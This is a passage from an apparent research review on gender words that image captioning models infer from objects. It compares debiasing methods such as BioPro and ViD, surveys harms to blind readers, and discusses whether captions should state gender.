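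The biased training captions account for only part of the improvement. Hirota and colleagues found that training the repair model on randomly damaged captions cut UpDn's LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, compared with 1.5 for the full method. But random damage did not reduce gender errors, so the biased captions seem to matter more for object-driven leakage.

### When the gender isn't visible

In *BioPro*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several remedies for captions of people whose gender is unclear, using two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They used COCO images for which Dora Zhao's annotators had either agreed on a gender or answered "unsure". The table gives the percentage of captions with a gender word.

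| Method | LLaVA-1.5, gender unclear | LLaVA-1.5, gender clear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 21.8 | 61.8 | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 69.0 | 93.4 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |

LIBRA made the guessing much worse. Every caption it was trained to restore contained a gender word, so it presumably learned to supply one. A method can therefore reduce both gender errors and LIC while adding gender words that no visible evidence supports.

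BioPro, a method from Lin and colleagues, works without training the captioning model. It compares 5,000 pairs of generated images that differ mainly in the person's gender and finds the directions along which the model's internal vectors differ most between paired images. If a new image has only a weak component in the main gender direction, BioPro treats the gender as unclear and removes the gender components before the model writes the caption. If the component is strong, BioPro leaves the vectors unchanged.

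BioPro's selection is imperfect. For LLaVA-1.5, gender words fell by 13 points where gender was unclear and by 12 where it was clear. For LLaVA-NeXT, they fell by less than 4 points where gender was unclear and by more than 8 where it was clear. Caption quality hardly changed, with METEOR going from 0.317 to 0.315 for LLaVA-1.5. The test counts gender words but doesn't identify what caused them, so the reduction could come from fewer object-driven guesses or a weaker default. If a skateboard produced a strong enough "male" component by itself, BioPro would not change the caption.

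### More weight on the image

In *ViD*, Zhipeng Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) change how strongly a vision-language model draws on the image as it writes, again without retraining it. LLaVA's gender score on COCO rose from 0.671 to 0.998, where 1 is best. The paper's formula gives 0 for a correct gender and 1 for a wrong one, so the published score is presumably the reverse, the share of correct answers. The score excludes answers without a gender word.

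These results are hard to compare with ordinary captioning. Zhipeng Zhao and colleagues report that LLaVA stated a gender in nearly every answer under most of the methods they tested, whereas LLaVA-1.5 did so in 80% of Lin and colleagues' captions of people whose gender was clear. Zhao and colleagues' prompt may have led the model to state a gender. Giving the image more weight should reduce the influence of language habits, but the kitchen is in the image too, and the test does not separate its effect from the person's. ViD's captions scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of fluency, which doesn't show whether they described the images equally well. On a test of whether an object is present, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.1%, while that of another model, Shikra, fell from 81.7% to 79.8%.

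### Synthetic example images

Xiang and colleagues address the narrower problem that sample captions in a prompt can shift a model's errors towards one gender. They keep the sample captions but replace the photographs with pictures that an image generator made from those captions. The method needs no training, and the pictures only have to be made once.

The gender gap is the difference between the error rates for men and women, counting only captions that state a gender. With eight examples of women in the prompt, Phi-3.5's gap shrank from 2.5 points to 1.6 with one image generator and 1.9 with another. With eight examples of men, Idefics3's gap shrank from 2.9 points to 2.8 and 2.6. Most of the other changes were also below half a point, and a few widened the gap. Most models also stated gender less often. CLIPScore typically changed by less than 0.5, so the loss in caption quality was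 negligible.

The study doesn't establish why the generated pictures help. They may contain fewer incidental cues than photographs, but the experiment did not vary the objects, so it can't show a reduction in object-driven leakage. It also did not measure classifier leakage. Leaving out the examples would avoid the shift altogether, but they raised Phi-3.5's BLEU-4 score from 18.9 with no examples to about 36 with eight.

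## Who is harmed by gender words drawn from objects, and should captions state gender?

When a caption calls a man in a kitchen "a woman", it misgenders him and repeats the stereotype that links women with kitchens. The misgendering harms him, while the stereotype can harm any woman, including those who never appear in a photograph.

*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) defines representational harms as harms that occur when some social groups appear in a less favorable light than others, which affects what people believe about them. It divides these harms into five types, using a taxonomy that Katzman and colleagues developed for image tagging. The examples in the table are invented.

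| Type of harm | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Imposes an identity on someone without consent | "a man" for a non-binary person |
| Reifying | Presents a link between appearance and a group as natural | "a man" for anyone with short hair |
| Stereotyping | Repeats an oversimplified belief that supports a social hierarchy | "a woman" for a man at a stove |
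| Erasing | Fails to recognize people or things associated with a group | "a man" for a woman on a motorcycle |
| Demeaning | Casts a group as lower in status | "a girl" for an adult woman |

### Correct captions based on an object

Suppose 100 photographs each show one person in a kitchen, 50 of them women and 50 men, and a model writes "a woman" every time because of the kitchen. It misgenders the 50 men, and people who rely on the captions would think the photographs show 100 women in kitchens instead of 50.

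The captions of the women don't misgender anyone, because the gender word is correct even though it comes from the objects in the image rather than from the person. At most, they repeat a stereotype, but no more than any true caption of a woman in a kitchen does.

When nobody can see a person's gender in a photograph, a caption with the word "woman" may be right by luck, but it presents a guess as something visible.

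### Evidence of harm to the people in the photographs

Bhargava gives examples of a captioning model using male words for women riding a bike, riding a boat and playing soccer, although the photographs showed enough to recognize them as women. Each caption misgenders a woman and hides that she was doing something the training data mostly show men doing. A reader who relied on such captions would think women do these things less often than the photographs show.

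Wang and colleagues looked for harms in captions by VinVL, then a leading captioning model. They found at least one word that the image didn't appear to support in 65% of its COCO captions (11,328 of 17,360). About two thirds of these cases involved something visible in principle but missing from the labels people had given the image. The rest involved words that were too specific or described something a photograph can't show.

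Wang and colleagues call the 65% an overinclusive upper bound because the human labels are incomplete and the program counted "street" as too specific when the label was "road", so the figure is not a rate of stereotyping. They also ran the test on 14,560 images from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of web images and text, and got 79%, with the same reservation.

Their second test is more informative. For each of the 500 most common kinds of object, they asked whether VinVL was equally likely to mention it when the largest person in the image was labeled male or female, after allowing for the sizes and positions of the objects. They found a significant difference for 23 kinds. That number alone is weak evidence, because 500 tests at the usual 95% level would produce about 25 such differences by chance. (They had enough data to test only some of the 500, so the expected number is lower.)

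The tie is one of the 23. VinVL was less likely to mention a tie when the person was labeled female, even though the women in the published examples are in the foreground and wearing the ties. Here gender affects the object word, the reverse of object-driven leakage, but either error keeps the reader from learning that a woman is wearing a tie. A model may call her a man because of her tie, as in the photograph from Tang and colleagues, or call her a woman and leave out the tie.

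### Blind readers

A sighted reader can compare a caption with the photograph. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), an interview study with 26 blind people, found that they check AI descriptions by experimenting with the tool, using their other senses, asking sighted people and comparing devices. These methods work better for checking a description of a room than a description of a stranger in an online photograph, because the reader can't hear the stranger's voice.

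Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI, an app feature that describes photographs using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Three had noticed problems with gender. One said the app had mistaken a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. Another said it had just called a short-haired woman "a person".

In both examples, the person's hair caused the problem, not an object. This doesn't show that object-driven errors are rare, since a blind user who discovers a wrong gender word usually can't find out what caused it. None of the interview studies described here traced an error to an object, so they show how wrong or missing gender words affect people, but not how often objects cause the errors.

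*It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of those effects. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads text aloud, for 60 to 90 minutes each. All the participants were people of color, non-binary or transgender, and some of the people of color were also non-binary or transgender. They were recruited through leaders of activist groups, so they had probably thought more about these questions than most blind people.

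Nineteen participants knew that others had misrepresented their race or gender. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said being misrepresented had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 people of color. Most of these experiences involved other people, but some involved software. Microsoft's Seeing AI app sometimes described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. The participant found this funny and frustrating.

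One participant pointed out that a wrong caption provides "our first visual image of the photo", which the reader then has to unlearn. Another worried that biased descriptions would strengthen prejudice among blind people, who might have no other source to correct them. Most participants said they didn't trust AI descriptions and would ask a person about anything important, but Bennett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that screen reader users may trust AI descriptions too much.

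### Should captions state gender?

The three main positions are that captions should always use neutral words, that they should state gender only when the person's appearance makes it clear, and that they should state it only when we know how the person describes their own gender. None of them allows a model to infer gender from a kitchen, so the case against object-driven leakage doesn't depend on which one is right. They disagree about how to describe people who are clearly visible.

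The strongest reason for always using gender-neutral words in captions is that appearance doesn't determine gender, so even a perfect view of someone can lead to the wrong word. Leaving out gender words also prevents objects in the image from influencing them.

Captions that omit gender leave out information that some blind and low-vision people want. In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of 21 blind and low-vision people, one participant complained that the description "two people" is less helpful because it omits gender and skin tone. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people and found that what they wanted from a description depended on where the image appeared. But according to Xie and colleagues, gender was one of the details they wanted across different kinds of website.

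Nineteen participants in Bennett and colleagues' study wanted to know what people looked like when the conversation was about identity. One man got into an argument online with an activist who accused him of talking to her as men typically talk to women. He hadn't known she was a woman, which a sighted person might have guessed from her profile picture.

A compromise is to describe what is visible, such as hair and clothes, without naming a gender. Twenty-four of the 25 participants preferred this when the describer couldn't confirm someone's identity. Wan and colleagues point out that such descriptions leave readers to infer gender, and their experiment showed that many of these phrases already suggest one. Two of Bennett and colleagues' participants objected that a sighted describer who makes an assumption about someone's identity should share it with blind readers.

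Captions could state gender only when appearance makes it clear. The best argument for this policy is equal access, since a sighted person gets an impression of gender at a glance. One participant argued that blind people should get comparable information, because leaving it out implies that they don't need it or don't make judgments based on it.

But a clear appearance can still mislead. Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* describes a 2019 study in which University of Colorado Boulder researchers tested commercial services on more than 2,000 Instagram images. The services misclassified trans men about 30% of the time and non-binary people every time. They analyzed faces and did not write captions, but any system that can only choose between "man" and "woman" will mislabel every non-binary person it assigns a gender.

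The policy also treats people unequally. The Be My AI user reported that the app describes a woman with long hair as "a woman" but one with short hair as "a person". The second caption is true, but a reader who knows that the app usually states gender may infer that something about the woman is unusual.

Reducing leakage by training a captioning model to look at the person can prevent stereotypes about kitchens while leaving stereotypes about hair in place. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) suggests testing an image tagger for reifying gender by changing a person's appearance and checking whether the gender tags change. A captioning model that ignored the kitchen and relied entirely on hair and build would pass a test for object-driven leakage, but its gender words would change with the person's appearance.

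Captions could state gender only as the person describes it. This is the only policy that can correctly describe a non-binary person as non-binary. Participants in Bennett and colleagues' study always wanted descriptions of themselves to use their own words. One suggestion was to let social media users opt in to having their profile pronouns added to descriptions of their photographs.

For most photographs, however, a captioning model has no such account. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) compares Facebook with museums, where people write descriptions by hand. Human writers have more opportunity to look for such an account. Disclosure also carries risks. Participants who had not made their gender public wanted to control who could read which description, and some feared that minorities would be pressured to reveal more than they wished.

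A model may not use information about a person's identity even when it is provided. *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions* (2025) tested three AI tools on an image of a non-binary, autistic person. Without information about the person's identity, the tools mostly described a woman. Supplying it generally helped, but GPT-4o did not use a longer version, and one Gemini answer mixed up the pronouns. Correcting the gender also introduced a different stereotype, because some of the stories and biographies the tools then wrote gave the person a career in diversity and inclusion.

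A caption can combine these policies by using the person's own account where there is one and describing visible details where there isn't, and a reader who wants more can ask. This would give blind readers more than "a person" without presenting a guess as fact. It wouldn't satisfy everyone, because Bennett and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether AI should describe appearance at all. Six wanted such descriptions released despite the risk of bias, nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with the problems, and ten doubted that AI was suitable for it. But 24 of the 25 agreed that people must have control over how AI describes them.

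### What companies do

In February 2020, Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with neutral ones in Cloud Vision, a service that developers use to label images, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes the company's reason, that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". The change applied to a labeling service, so it doesn't show how Google's vision-language models write captions.

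Microsoft lets developers decide whether captions state gender. Its Image Analysis 4.0 service uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" in captions by default, according to Microsoft, but developers can have it replace these words with "person". The documentation gives the example caption "a man pointing at a screen", with a confidence of 0.49. This score is for the whole caption, so developers can't tell from it how reliable the word "man" is.

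Microsoft's *Overview* of image descriptions for websites lists calling a male-identifying person a "woman" and an adult woman a "girl" among rare but embarrassing errors. It recommends the newer service because that service supports gender-neutral captions. These captions may still contain gendered words. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a user called mm reported that the neutral setting had produced "a person with her eyes closed".

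Microsoft has also removed a feature that predicted people's age and gender, according to its *Detect faces with the Azure AI Vision service*. But developers still receive a gender prediction by default in the captions.

### Captions as training data

Websites attach descriptions, called alt text, to their images for screen readers to read aloud. The 3.3 million captions in Conceptual Captions, the second dataset that Wang and colleagues used, come from alt text. If a website uses a captioning model to write its alt text, a later dataset collected in the same way may include the model's guesses alongside descriptions written by people.

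Suppose 100 photographs each show a person in a kitchen, and nobody can tell the person's gender. Human annotators write "woman" for 40, "person" for 35 and "man" for 25. A model that relies on the kitchen and always picks the most probable word writes "woman" for all 100. If a second model learns only from the first model's captions, it sees no examples of "person" or "man". If half of its training captions come from people and half from the first model, "woman" appears in 70%, up from 40% in the human captions.

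Replacing every gender word with "person" before reusing the captions would stop this, but the new model couldn't learn to state gender when it is visible. Stereotyped details, such as an invented pink dress, would also remain.

In the closest test of this kind of feedback, Chen and colleagues gradually replaced the real images in a training set with generated ones and found that bias did not consistently increase. This is a reason not to assume that reuse always makes bias worse, but generated images don't pass on a captioning model's choice of gender words. A direct test would be to train a series of captioning models, each on the previous model's captions, and count the gender words they write for people whose gender isn't visible.
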